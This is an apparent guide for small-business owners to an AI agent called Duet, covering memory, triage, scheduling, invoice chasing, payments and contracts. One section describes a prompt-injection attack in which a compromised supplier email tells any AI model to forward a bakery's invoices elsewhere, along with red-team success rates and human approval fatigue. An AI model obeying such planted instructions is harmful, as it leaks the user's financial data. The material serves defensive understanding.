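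### What memory keeps

Duet carries information from one task to the next in its conversation history and memory. It keeps this information until the user deletes the history or resets the memory, even if the user has disconnected the app it came from.

For example, an owner might connect payroll for a week to ask about overtime, then disconnect it. Duet's memory may still contain the assistant manager's pay, which could turn up in a staffing plan that the owner shares with the whole team. To remove it, the owner should disconnect payroll first, then delete the conversations that mention it and reset the memory. If payroll is still connected after the reset, a background check could read the records again.

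A reset probably also erases preferences the owner would like to keep, such as how the firm words its quotes, so it helps to have them written down elsewhere. Deleting the account removes everything Anthropic has stored for it.

### Instructions hidden in a supplier's email

Anybody can send an email to a business, and Duet will read it. This makes Duet a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page to make an agent do something its user did not ask for.

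Criminals who break into the mailbox of a bakery's flour supplier could send out the usual monthly price list with added instructions for any AI assistant to forward the bakery's recent invoices to another address. The baker might look only at the price of flour, but Duet would read the whole message. A language model receives both its user's request and the supplier's email as text, so it can mistake part of the email for an instruction.

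If the attacker fools Duet, several safeguards could still protect the invoices. The action classifier should flag the forwarding, because the baker never asked for it. The sensitive-information check might catch the customers' financial details, and the baker might get a card showing an unfamiliar address. In Claude Code, Anthropic also scans outside content before the model acts on it and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Duet's defences draw on Anthropic's research into browser agents, in which the company describes prompt injection as still an "active area of research".

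The criminals could also use an older fraud that needs no hidden instructions. They could write that the supplier has changed banks and give new account details. Duet might accurately report this in the morning brief, and the baker might then approve a payment to the wrong people, even though every safeguard had worked as intended. The baker can guard against this the same way as before AI, by calling the supplier on a number the bakery already has.

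### How Anthropic's agents did in tests

Anthropic has described how it tested Duet but has not published success or failure rates. It compared normal tasks with versions that contained injected instructions and versions that tempted Duet to exceed its authority. Anthropic also ran internal attack exercises and gave an outside security firm the source code to look for weaknesses. In late October, follow-up testing of the cloud browser and the sign-in form was still under way. All the numbers below come from other products or from the underlying model.

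The newest results are for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that runs Duet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

The one exception is text that users paste into the chat themselves. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became worse at resisting instructions in pasted text, though better at resisting them in web pages and tools. This is probably because pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, so the model trusts it more. An owner with a suspicious supplier email might copy it into the chat and ask, "Is this real?" It is safer to ask Duet to find the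 email in the inbox.

For the most detailed test, from July, Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code while the action classifier was on. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or the two other Claude models in the test. With the permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's programming tool with automatic review.

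The risk could be higher than zero successful attacks in 720 attempts suggests. If every attempt were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the limit for a new scenario is closer to 4%. In addition, Trajectory Labs had prepared the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

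A determined attacker did far better: Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded about 60 to 80% of the time with a targeted attack on Claude Code, on a small sample. A fixed set of attacks cannot measure what a skilled person will think of next, so the two results are compatible. Few criminals would put that much work into attacking a single bakery, but once an attack works, they can send it to ten thousand bakeries with almost no extra effort.

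Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in its internal tests of the Claude in Chrome extension with an older model, Opus 4.8. This is the closest figure for an agent in a browser, but it may not apply to Duet's cloud browser, which is a different system.

### Whether people read the cards

An approval card is useful only if the owner reads it. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) describes the person who approves as "the weakest part of the design". Neely thinks approval works while people are still learning what the system does, but once the requests become routine, it no longer provides real control.

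Anthropic's own data support him. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reported in May that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate proves little on its own, because most requests are harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command.

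Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Small business owners may do better than this. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a programming command is harder to read than an email to a customer. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people do read when a question is substantial and comes up rarely. But owners may read Duet's cards less carefully if they are on a phone between customers.

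Anthropic agrees that approval fatigue is a serious issue because "too many requests teach people to tap ...", and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks. Neely proposes fewer requests, a short list of actions that always need a person's approval, and a second check by a different system, and Duet already has some version of each.

But with fewer cards, Duet does more without asking, and the owner may not notice the change. A kind of email that produced a card in October might go out without one in January. Anthropic has not said how many cards a typical Duet user sees in a day or how many of them people reject, so there is no way yet to tell whether the number is right.

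In late October, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default in most Claude apps, in place of individual requests. Owners used to Duet's cards may therefore find that Claude Cowork doesn't stop at the same points.

### Starting settings for a small firm

Most of the caution available to an owner takes the form of instructions and habits. These are reasonable for the first month:

- Check that Duet supports the apps you plan to connect. According to a Taiwanese developer's summary of Anthropic's help page, Duet did not yet support Microsoft 365 in late October and could do only limited work in Slack. The Microsoft 365 read-only setup is therefore no use in Duet until that changes.
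- Tell Duet to draft every message to anyone outside the firm and wait for approval before sending it. Duet could misread or forget this, so test it first with an email to another address of your own.
- Keep payments out of Duet altogether. Confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by phone.
- Read cards at two fixed times a day, sitting down, instead of whenever the phone buzzes. Start with the recipient, then any amounts and attachments. If something is urgent, handle it yourself.
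- Ask Duet to open outside emails and documents through the connected app. Don't paste their text into the conversation.
- Enter a password only during a sign-in that you have just started.

Once a week, the owner should compare the Sent folder with the cards they remember approving. Messages sent without a card show what Duet considers routine more clearly than the phrase "potentially sensitive" does. If one contains a price or a promise, the owner can repeat the instruction to wait. If Duet ignores it again, the owner can disconnect the mailbox or switch to a connector that can only write drafts.

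Counting rejections also helps. An owner who has approved sixty cards in a row without changing a word may have a very good agent, or may have stopped reading. Checking the last ten against the original records will usually show which. If all ten are correct, the owner can let Duet send the most repetitive messages, such as appointment confirmations, without asking, and keep the cards for quotes, complaints and anything else where a mistake would be serious.

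## Finding missed messages and scheduling meetings

A busy owner may get 120 messages a day across email and Slack, of which perhaps six need an answer before closing time. Anthropic designed Duet to find those six. Vonk (2026), in *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, lists missed messages in Gmail and Slack among Anthropic's examples of what Duet is for. Vonk is a Dutch blogger who couldn't get into the preview, so he bases his description on Anthropic's documents.

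### How the morning brief comes together

Vonk describes the morning brief as a look through email and calendar. Anthropic describes it as covering all the connected apps, and the one in its café demonstration also includes delivery orders and a slide deck. That brief has five items, in this order:

| Item | Why it needs attention | What Duet has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | One of three finalists, Jenn, has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. | Interview invitations |
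| Northfield, a customer | It wants changes to a $410,000 renewal, including 60 days to pay | A summary of the changes |
| Chicago café | It opens on 14 November, and the health permit needs approval and $640 | The county's form |
| Investors | They meet on Thursday at 10 | An updated slide deck, with two slides to check |
| Customers | 27 delivery orders went wrong over the weekend, 19 of them from Valencia | Refunds |

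Anthropic wrote this brief as an illustration, so it shows what a good brief should look like but not how often Duet produces one. The last line may be the most useful, because someone reading 27 complaints one at a time could easily miss that most came from Valencia, presumably one of the cafés. The order is debatable. Jenn's deadline belongs at the top because it runs out that evening, but some café owners would deal with 27 unhappy customers before a slide deck for Thursday.

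Anthropic says the model uses its judgment for choices like these, so an owner has no list of ranking rules to consult. Anthropic's guide to Claude Cowork, *build a daily briefing across your tools*, gives some idea of what the model looks for. Cowork orders its briefing by priority and merges related items from different apps. In the sample briefing, Claude connects a Slack discussion about a supplier's contract, where a colleague has tagged the user, to a task due on Friday. Claude also includes a discussion about staff numbers in which nobody tagged the user, because it affects their request to hire someone. Duet probably relies on similar clues, such as deadlines, direct requests and links to the user's other work.

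Anthropic says that after the brief, Duet "goes quiet until something needs you". It also sends an alert when it finishes a task or needs information to continue. But in the demonstration, Duet also mentions a change that the owner doesn't have to act on. It says that the installation of an espresso machine has slipped to 10 November, four days before the café opens, and that the date still works.

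Owners can apparently choose how often Duet messages them and on which topics, according to *Claude Duet feels more like a productized inbox than a real agent* (claudenews, 2026). Vonk also describes channels, which are separate threads for different subjects that share one memory. A caterer could keep weddings in one channel and suppliers in another. Only the user can mark a task as done, so if an owner settles something by phone and doesn't close it in Duet, it may come up again the next day.

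### How long an alert can take

The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026) found five outlets reporting that Duet checks connected apps only every few hours. Vonk attributes that interval to Anthropic, as does EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026). Vonk also warns that something urgent can arrive between two checks. Anthropic's announcement makes the checking sound closer to continuous, describing Duet as keeping tabs on connected apps throughout the day, and the publication Every called it "always-on".

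"Every few hours" is vague, so suppose Duet checks at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m. A message that arrives at 12:05 waits almost four hours, and one that arrives at 3:55 waits five minutes. If messages arrive evenly through the day, the average wait is two hours and the maximum is four. The total delay also includes the time before the owner looks at the phone.

An average wait of two hours is fine for a question about next month's prices but too long for a customer who expects an answer within the hour. With checks every four hours, Duet could alert the owner in time only if the message arrived in the last hour before a check, and the chance of that is one in four. Checking every two hours would raise the chance to one in two and cut the average wait to an hour, but Duet would then make twelve checks a day instead of six and use up the subscriber's allowance faster.

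Duet is therefore the wrong tool for emergencies. A plumber who takes emergency work should keep normal phone notifications on for the email address customers use, and put a phone number in the automatic reply. Duet can still find messages the plumber saw at lunchtime, meant to answer and forgot.

### Why urgency is hard to judge

Reynar (2026), in *What Claude Duet needs to know to judge what's urgent*, argues that judging what is urgent in a company depends on facts spread across everyone's email. Reynar's company, this+that, sells software that collects such facts, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the café demonstration supports it. Duet can put Jenn at the top only if it has read somewhere that her other offer expires at 6 p.m. If she had told the hiring manager about the deadline by phone, her latest email might say only that she enjoyed meeting the team, and Duet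 would have no reason to rank it first.

The missing fact could also be in an app that the owner hasn't connected. Suppose a customer emails a caterer on Thursday morning to raise Saturday's numbers from 40 guests to 55. The email sounds relaxed, and the event is two days away. But the fish supplier stops taking orders at noon on Thursday, a deadline that appears only on its website. Duet might reasonably put the message on Friday's list, when it would be too late to order fish for the 15 extra guests.

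Missing facts can also cause false alarms. A customer sends an angry email with "URGENT" in the subject line, and an assistant calls her and fixes the problem within ten minutes. Duet has access to the email but not the call, so it alerts the owner.

Anthropic offers the preview only on individual plans, so Duet will normally see one person's accounts. This is less of a problem for a sole trader with one inbox than for a firm of six, where the bookkeeper may know that a customer is about to leave while the owner's inbox holds only a polite question from that customer about the contract.

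Even when it has all the facts, Duet can misread a thread or misjudge urgency, a weakness Dotson reported at launch. Mistakes are likely in long threads, because an agent searching a mailbox may judge each conversation from a short preview and miss a last reply that says "never mind, we sorted it out". Tone can also mislead it. For example, "No rush, but the ceiling is dripping again" describes an urgent problem even though the sender says it can wait.

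An owner can reduce these errors by giving Duet the facts and rules that a new receptionist would need. Vonk does something similar in the version he is building for himself. His scheduled tasks can't judge when something is worth a message, so he writes that down as a rule. For the caterer, the instructions might read:

- The fish order closes at noon on Thursday. Tell me about any change to weekend numbers before then.
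- Treat allergies, cancellations and changes of venue as urgent, whatever the tone of the message.
- Open the whole thread and read the latest reply before deciding that something can wait.
- If you can't tell whether a message is urgent, include it.

None of this makes Duet check more often. If the caterer needs to know about changes before noon and Duet's last check was at nine, she still has to check the inbox herself. If a phone call changes a deadline, she also has to send Duet a short message, which she can dictate from the van.

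### Measuring what Duet catches

An owner can check how well Duet sorts messages by comparing its choices with their own. In an invented example, 120 messages arrive in a day and 6 need a reply that day. Duet flags 8 messages, including 5 of those 6.

| | Needed a reply that day | Could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Duet flagged it | 5 | 3 |
| Duet did not flag it | 1 | 111 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that were important, here 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of important messages that Duet flagged, here 5 out of 6, or 83%. Overall accuracy is much less useful because an agent that never flagged anything would score 95%, close to Duet's 97% (116 of 120 messages sorted correctly).

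On these figures, Duet raised three false alarms and missed one message, and the miss may well have cost more. If the owner takes a minute to dismiss each false alarm and values work time at $60 an hour, the three false alarms cost $3. The missed message might be from a customer asking whether the firm can still start on her bathroom on Monday. If she gets no reply and gives someone else a job that would have brought the firm $300 in profit, the miss cost as much as 300 false alarms.

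It makes sense, then, for the owner to let Duet flag too much at first and later remove topics that never matter. But people who get forty alerts a day stop reading them, just as they stop reading approval requests. claudenews describes the same trade-off between an agent that is too timid and misses things and a noisy one that uses up the allowance.

Precision is easy to measure because the owner sees every alert anyway. To measure recall, somebody has to read the messages that Duet did not flag. A practical way is to go through the inbox and Slack at the end of the day and star everything that needed an answer that day. This should happen before opening Duet's list, because people tend to agree with a list they have already seen. The spam folder and new replies in old threads are worth including. Messages that arrived after Duet's last check should be counted separately, because Duet hadn't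 seen them.

One day is too short to estimate Duet's recall precisely. With 5 out of 6 messages found, its long-run recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the owner repeats the exercise for ten similar days and Duet finds 50 out of 60, the range narrows to roughly 72% to 91%. Ten evenings is a lot of time for someone running a shop, so checking only messages from existing customers would be a reasonable shortcut.

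The reason for each miss is more useful than the percentage. If Duet lacked a fact, the owner can connect another app or write the fact down. If Duet had the whole thread and still got it wrong, a clearer rule may help. If Duet misses the same kind of message three times, the owner should go back to checking for it personally.

### Scheduling one meeting

Once someone finds an important message, they often need to arrange a conversation about it. Suppose Dana runs a kitchen-fitting firm in Chicago. Her client Priya lives in Denver and writes by email, and her installer Luis uses Slack. Dana asks Duet to set up a 45-minute video call with both of them this week about a change to the countertop.

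Duet first has to collect everybody's constraints and convert them to one time zone. Denver is an hour behind Chicago.

| Person | Source | Constraint | In Chicago time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Gmail | Tuesday or Thursday, between 2 and 4 in Denver | Tuesday or Thursday, 3 to 5 |
| Luis | Slack | On a job until 3:30 on Tuesday; leaves at 4:30 on Thursday | The same |
| Dana | Google Calendar | A tentative hold from 4 to 5 on Tuesday; a supplier call from 3 to 3:30 on Thursday | The same |

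On Tuesday, all three are free only from 3:30 to 4, which is too short unless Dana gives up her hold. On Thursday, they are free from 3:30 to 4:30, so Duet should propose Thursday at 3:30 Chicago time, which is 2:30 in Denver. The email to Priya should include both times.

Duet can misread a time zone. Priya wrote "between 2 and 4" and didn't mention that she meant Denver time. If Duet reads that as Chicago time, Thursday at 2 looks free for everyone, and nothing in the email it drafts will reveal the mistake. The call would start at 1 for Priya, outside the hours she gave. Dana can prevent this by asking Duet to list each person's constraints, with their sources, before it proposes a time. She can read the list in a few seconds and catch the error, because she knows where Priya lives.

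Dana's calendar should have a hold on Thursday at 3:30 while Duet waits for Priya's answer, so that Dana doesn't offer the same time to another client. Once Priya agrees, Duet can create the event, add the guests and the video link, and prepare the invitation. Dana may see an approval card before the invitation goes out, but she should not count on it unless she has told Duet to wait.

Slack may be the weak point, because Duet reportedly could do only limited work there in late October. Dana should first test whether Duet can find Luis's message. If it can't, she can type in his hours and tell him the meeting time herself.

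At 12:30 on Thursday, Priya emails to ask to move the call to Friday. If Duet checks at noon and again at 4, it won't see her request until half an hour after the call was due to start, when Dana and Luis are already waiting on the line, so Dana needs to check her own inbox on the day of a meeting. When Duet does move the call, it should change the existing event, because creating a second one would leave the Thursday call on everybody's calendar.

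### Common mistakes in invitations

Time zones cause trouble even when every message names the city. Most of Arizona doesn't change its clocks, so a weekly call at 10 a.m. in Chicago is at 8 a.m. in Phoenix in summer and 9 a.m. in winter. A client used to joining at 8 will be an hour early after Chicago's clocks change in November. Calendar apps handle this correctly if the event has the right time zone, but an agent that writes "same time as usual" in an email may get it wrong.

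Dates need the same care. In the café demonstration, Duet asks the county to inspect the new branch on 6 or 7 November. In 2026, 7 November is a Saturday, when many county offices are closed. The county would presumably choose the Friday, but the branch opens a week later, so losing the second date leaves the café less room to reschedule. If the owner tells Duet to write the weekday beside every date, this kind of mistake is much easier to spot.

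A tentative hold can mean different things. Dana might have blocked out Tuesday afternoon for a possible dentist's appointment, or for a quiet hour she would give up for a client. Calendar apps let users mark an event as "free" or "busy", and Duet may book over one marked "free". Dana could name all her flexible events "HOLD" and tell Duet to ask before booking over one and to leave all other events alone.

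Most double bookings come from a calendar that Duet can't see. If Dana keeps her children's school events in a personal calendar, she has to connect it or copy the busy times into one that Duet can see. Travel is another cause. An electrician with a job from 1 to 2 on one side of the city and another from 2 to 3 on the other has no conflict on the calendar, but will be late for the second customer. Duet needs a rule such as "leave 40 minutes between jobs at different addresses".

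Inviting the wrong person can do the most damage, and it could happen if a business has two customers named Maria. In the demonstration, the user asks Duet to send a deck to Elena at Harbor, an investment firm, and the draft is addressed to "Elena, Harbor Ventures". That identifies her if Harbor has only one Elena. But a name alone is weak evidence of who someone is, so the owner should check the full email address.

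The text of an invitation goes to every guest. If Duet fills in the description from Dana's Slack conversation with Luis, Priya could read that the supplier charges $900 for a countertop Dana is selling her for $1,600. Guests can often see one another's email addresses too, so a therapist or an accountant who invites several clients to the same event may reveal them to one another. A safe default is to have Duet include only the subject and the joining details in the description.

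### Trying it before relying on it

Anthropic has published no success rates for Duet's handling of email or calendars. The Stochastic Parrot mentions two hands-on reviews from launch that considered whether an agent has to nudge the user to count as proactive. That is a fair question about Duet, but first impressions can't show how many important messages Duet would miss in a month.

Scheduling is easier to test than triage because the right answer is usually clear. An owner can ask a friend or an employee to play the customer and give Duet ten requests over a week or two. At least one request should involve another time zone, one a tentative hold, and one a contact who shares a first name with somebody else. In another, the person playing the customer should accept the meeting and then ask to move it. A booking succeeds only if the right people have one invitation, for the right time, with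 a working link or address, and no old event remains on anyone's calendar.

Ten successes would be encouraging, though an agent that fails a quarter of the time would still handle ten requests in a row without a mistake about one time in 18. After ten successes, the owner could let Duet arrange routine calls but keep checking the invitations for job interviews, meetings with large customers and meetings that someone has to travel to.

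## Chasing unpaid invoices, paying bills and getting signatures

The facts about a late invoice are usually in several places. QuickBooks has the invoice, Stripe or the bank has the payment, and any complaint about the work is in the owner's inbox. If Duet reads only QuickBooks, it can draft a payment reminder to a customer who paid last week.

Anthropic has published detailed instructions for chasing unpaid invoices, but not for Duet. The instructions are in *invoice-chase*, a skill in the Claude for Small Business plugin, and *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* covers only Claude Cowork. Duet picks up skills from a user's existing Claude account, so the plugin may also work in Duet. If it doesn't, an owner can type the same steps into Duet as a request.

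### The steps in order

| Step | Where | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| List overdue invoices | QuickBooks | Anthropic and Intuit |
| Look for recent payments | Stripe, PayPal and similar services | Anthropic |
| Match payouts with bank deposits | Bank feed | Anthropic, for closing the month's books |
| Search for disputes and promises | Gmail | Inferred, because Claude can search the inbox |
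| Draft the reminders | Claude | Anthropic |
| Get the owner's approval | Claude | Anthropic |
| Send | QuickBooks, PayPal or email | Anthropic and Intuit |
| Record the reply | QuickBooks | Inferred, because the connector can edit invoices |

The connector's page, Anthropic's *Intuit QuickBooks*, lists tools for searching invoices and running an aging report, which sorts unpaid invoices by how late they are. Under the skill, Claude lists every invoice more than one day past due. Owners who don't want to bother customers that early can tell Claude to wait until, for example, day 15, and it saves the change for the next run.

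**Payments.** Claude then checks whether each late customer has paid recently. It looks back 14 days in Stripe, Square and Shopify, but only 7 in PayPal, because longer searches tend to exceed PayPal's limit on requests. If it finds a payment, it marks the customer "possibly paid — verify" and drafts no reminder. Payment services identify customers by email address, while accounting software uses names, so Claude matches on email where it can. If only the name matches, the customer stays on the reminder list with a warning.

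These windows are short, so if a customer paid through Stripe 20 days ago and the payment never reached QuickBooks, Claude won't find it and will draft a reminder. Telling Duet to search from the date of each invoice is safer.

**Bank deposits.** Checks and bank transfers don't appear in Stripe, so the bank's records are the only place to find them. Card payments reach the bank after Stripe deducts its fee. If a customer pays $900 and the fee is $26.40, the bank receives $873.60, often as part of a larger deposit. Anthropic's *month-end-prep*, a skill for closing the books, has Claude compare the deposit with Stripe's payout after fees. It allows the dates to differ by two days and flags any difference of 50 cents or more between the amounts. The QuickBooks connector's page lists no tool that is clearly for reading the bank feed, so the owner may have to upload a bank statement or do this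 match in QuickBooks.

**Email.** The main instructions for *invoice-chase* don't include searching email for disputes or promises to pay, so the owner has to ask for it. Duet should search for the invoice number as well as the customer's name, since a complaint may come from a colleague of the customer whom the business has never billed.

**Drafting and approval.** Claude writes one email per customer, even if the customer owes for several invoices. Customers who have paid reliably in the past get a gentle note, and habitual late payers get a firmer one. The owner sees a summary table and the full text of each email. One approval covers the whole batch, but Claude has to ask again if anyone then changes a draft or adds a customer. It is unclear whether Duet would show such a batch as one approval card or several. Duet may also send some messages without asking, so an owner should tell it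 to hold all reminders for approval.

**Sending.** Under the skill, Claude sends reminders for PayPal invoices through PayPal and puts all the others in the owner's Drafts folder. An owner who types "send these" and closes the app may therefore have sent only the PayPal reminders. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* announces that the connector itself can send reminders for overdue invoices. The connector's page also describes this feature, with a preview and the owner's confirmation, but none of the tool names listed there refers to reminders. It would be sensible to test this first on a small invoice addressed to yourself.

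**Recording the reply.** Neither company describes what should happen when the customer answers. If the customer promises to pay on 30 October, Duet can save the date in its memory and check for the money the following Monday. But a bookkeeper can't see that memory, so the promise should also go in a note on the invoice in QuickBooks. Duet should not change the due date to match, because the invoice would then drop off the overdue list and look as if it had never been late.

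### Five invoices on 21 October

Suppose a sign maker asks Duet on 21 October which customers to chase. The business has five open invoices in QuickBooks.

| Invoice | Amount | QuickBooks | Other apps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,200 | 50 days late | No payment or complaint | Send a reminder |
| B | $1,150 | 16 days late | No payment or complaint | Send a reminder |
| C | $900 | Past due | Stripe: paid on 12 October | Record the payment |
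| D | $2,600 | Past due | Gmail: the customer says two signs have the wrong logo | The owner replies |
| E | $780 | Not yet due | Nothing to look up | Wait |

The due date in QuickBooks rules out E, so a search of QuickBooks alone would leave A, B, C and D to chase, for a total of $8,850. Checking Stripe removes C and lowers the total to $7,950. Checking Gmail then removes D and lowers it to $5,350.

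If Duet follows *invoice-chase* as written, without an email search, it stops at $7,950 and drafts a reminder for D. The reminder is probably the most damaging mistake in the example, because the customer has complained about the work and is waiting for an answer. A request for $2,600 would suggest to her that nobody read her email.

C could also have gone wrong if the customer had paid through PayPal. The customer paid through Stripe nine days before the search, which is within the skill's 14-day window for Stripe. The PayPal window is only 7 days, so the search would have missed the payment.

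The $5,350 is the amount to chase today, but the business may be owed more. The customer with the wrong logos might still pay all of the $2,600, or part of it after a discount, so the sign maker should neither write it off nor count on it in a cash forecast.

This request covers the gaps in the skill:

> List every overdue QuickBooks invoice. For each one, look for payments in Stripe since the invoice date, and search Gmail for the customer's name and the invoice number. Show me the balance, due date, any payment, the customer's latest email and what you suggest. Don't send anything.

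To check the answer, the sign maker can open the aging report in QuickBooks and compare its past-due total with the sum of Duet's groups. Here the reminders ($5,350), the payment ($900) and the dispute ($2,600) add up to $8,850. The report's full total is $9,630 because it also includes invoice E, which isn't past due. If Duet's groups added up to less than the past-due total, Duet would have missed an invoice. Matching totals don't prove that Duet put each invoice in the right group, so it is also worth opening the Stripe payment and the customer's email.

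A's customer has always paid on time before, so a gentle reminder makes sense despite the size of the debt:

> Hi Tom, invoice 2071 for $4,200 was due on 1 September, and I can't find a payment for it. Could you let me know when you expect to pay? If you've already sent it, tell me the date and I'll look again. And if anything was wrong with the signs, I'd like to hear about it.

The last sentence is there for complaints that never reached the inbox, such as something Tom said to the installer.

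### Reminders that go wrong

A customer can get the same reminder twice if QuickBooks also sends automatic reminders or a bookkeeper has already emailed them. If an invoice appears in both Stripe and QuickBooks, Duet could also count it as two debts. It is best for the owner to send reminders from one system and turn them off in the others. Searching the Sent folder for each invoice number before approving a batch will catch most of the remaining duplicates, but not reminders that QuickBooks or PayPal sent directly.

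A reminder can also go out of date before Duet sends it. If Duet drafts the batch at 8 a.m. and the owner approves it at 5 p.m., a customer may have paid at lunchtime. Duet should search for payments again just before it sends anything.

Partial payments cause two problems. If Tom has already paid $2,000 of his $4,200, a reminder for the full amount will annoy him. Comparing the amount in the email with the balance on the invoice catches this. The second problem is that the skill excludes any customer who has paid in the last 14 days, whatever the payment was for. If Tom bought a $60 replacement bracket last week, Claude would mark him "possibly paid" and draft no reminder for the $4,200, the largest debt on the list. An owner who reads "possibly paid" as "paid" could lose track of the debt for weeks, so the owner needs to check which invoice each of these customers paid.

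If a reminder goes to the wrong person, one customer may learn about another's debts. This is most likely when two customers have similar names or when the address in QuickBooks belongs to someone who has left the company. The owner can compare the full address on the approval card with the one used to reply to the last invoice. For a large debt, it is worth calling to ask who handles payments now.

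Customers also need a way to pay. Duet should not put the firm's full bank account number in a reminder, and the check on outgoing messages might stop an attached invoice that shows one. A QuickBooks payment link avoids the problem, but Intuit offers some payment features only to businesses with a QuickBooks Payments account. According to Intuit's *How to create and send invoices with AI*, payments made this way are recorded directly in the books, which would also have prevented the confusion over invoice C.

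The due date in QuickBooks may be wrong. In Anthropic's café demonstration, a customer called Northfield wants 60 days to pay. If the café agrees but QuickBooks is still set to 30, an invoice dated 1 September will look overdue from 2 October, although Northfield has until 31 October. Whenever a contract changes the payment terms, somebody has to change them in QuickBooks too.

### How Duet pays a bill

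The same demonstration shows Duet paying the $640 fee for the café's health permit. A payment request appears in the conversation with the amount, an eight-minute countdown, and buttons marked "Approve in Link" and "Not now". Once the owner approves it, Duet reports that the fee is paid.

Link is a payment wallet from Stripe that stores a customer's cards and bank accounts. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* explains how the wallet works with AI agents in general. It doesn't mention Duet, so some details may differ, but the permit payment probably goes roughly like this:

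1. Duet looks at how the county takes payment. A government website is likely to have an ordinary card form.
2. Duet sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The description must be at least 100 characters long, because it is what the owner reads before deciding.
3. The owner approves or declines in Link.
4. Link issues a one-time card number for that purchase, and Duet enters it in the county's form. The county never gets the owner's real card number, and neither does Duet.

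Stripe gives customers 30 minutes to respond to a payment request. If the owner misses it, perhaps while driving, the request expires, the payment isn't made, and Duet has to create a new request. The delay hardly matters for a packaging order, but it could matter for a county permit fee due that day.

The final price may be higher than the one the owner approved. If the county adds a $16 card fee, bringing the total to $656, Duet has to raise the amount and ask the owner again before paying.

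If a page freezes after Duet clicks "Pay", the owner could end up paying twice. Stripe recommends that agents attach a unique label to each purchase, so that repeating a request with the same label returns the original request instead of creating a new one. The one-time card also can't be used again. But if Duet starts over with a new label, the owner will see a second request for $640 that looks just like the first. Before approving it, the owner should check Link's history and ask the county whether it has received the fee.

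Link works best for purchases and fees that a business can pay by card. Many suppliers want a bank transfer, and Duet won't move money between bank accounts even with approval, so the owner will need to pay those bills through the bank. Duet can still do much of the preparation, such as using the QuickBooks connector to see which bills are coming due and finding the original order and delivery note for each one.

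Anthropic warns in *month-end-prep* that the QuickBooks total for unpaid bills can mislead because it subtracts credits from suppliers. If a sign maker owes one supplier $1,200 and has a $1,500 credit with another, the summary could show –$300 overdue, as if there were nothing to pay. Duet should list the bills one by one and add them up itself.

### Fake and duplicate bills

Criminals send invoices for things a business never bought, such as $385 for a "directory listing renewal". The amount is small enough for a busy owner to approve without thinking, and Duet may present the invoice in the same format as a real bill. An approval card shows the payee and the amount, but not whether anybody ordered the service.

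The best check is to match every bill with an order and evidence of delivery. An owner can tell Duet to list separately any bill missing either one and to name what is missing. Regular bills such as rent have no delivery note, so Duet can compare their amount and payee with last month's bill.

An invoice from a real supplier can contain a criminal's bank details. Under the *invoice-chase* skill, Claude passes any change of bank details to the owner without acting on it and explains how to verify it. As with the flour supplier's price list, the owner verifies it by calling a number the business already has, never one from the invoice.

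Honest suppliers cause duplicates too, often by emailing a PDF and then posting a paper copy. When Claude closes the month's books, it looks for two payments of the same amount to the same supplier within five days. The short window avoids false alarms about weekly bills, but Anthropic acknowledges that it misses a double payment three weeks apart. Searching for the supplier's invoice number before each payment catches duplicates however far apart they are, unless the supplier has reissued the bill under a new number.

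### Sending a contract through DocuSign

Docusign is a service for signing documents online. *A Developer Guide to Using Claude with the Docusign MCP Connector* (Jayaraman) describes how Claude can send a document for signature from a template and check whether the recipients have signed. A template is a standard contract with blank fields for details such as the customer's name and the price. Like the other connectors, this one can do only what the user's Docusign account allows.

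Suppose the sign maker wins a $6,500 job and wants the customer to sign the standard contract. Duet would take the price and dates from the agreed quote, fill in the template and add the customer as a signer. The owner should open the document in DocuSign and compare it with the quote before it goes out. Once Duet has sent it, the owner can ask which contracts are still unsigned, and Duet can draft a reminder.

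In *Questions about installing and using Docusign MCP Server connectors*, a support discussion opened by Brendyn.Alexander (2026), a user reported in June that Claude created a document from his template but left the fields empty. It had worked a few days earlier. DocuSign's staff confirmed that he should set them as "sender" fields, which the sender fills in. He suspected that his demo account lacked the necessary permission. One person's experience doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but a contract with no price is serious enough to justify opening every document.

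The connector may also still be changing. Jayaraman describes it as generally available, while a DocuSign employee called it an open beta in September.

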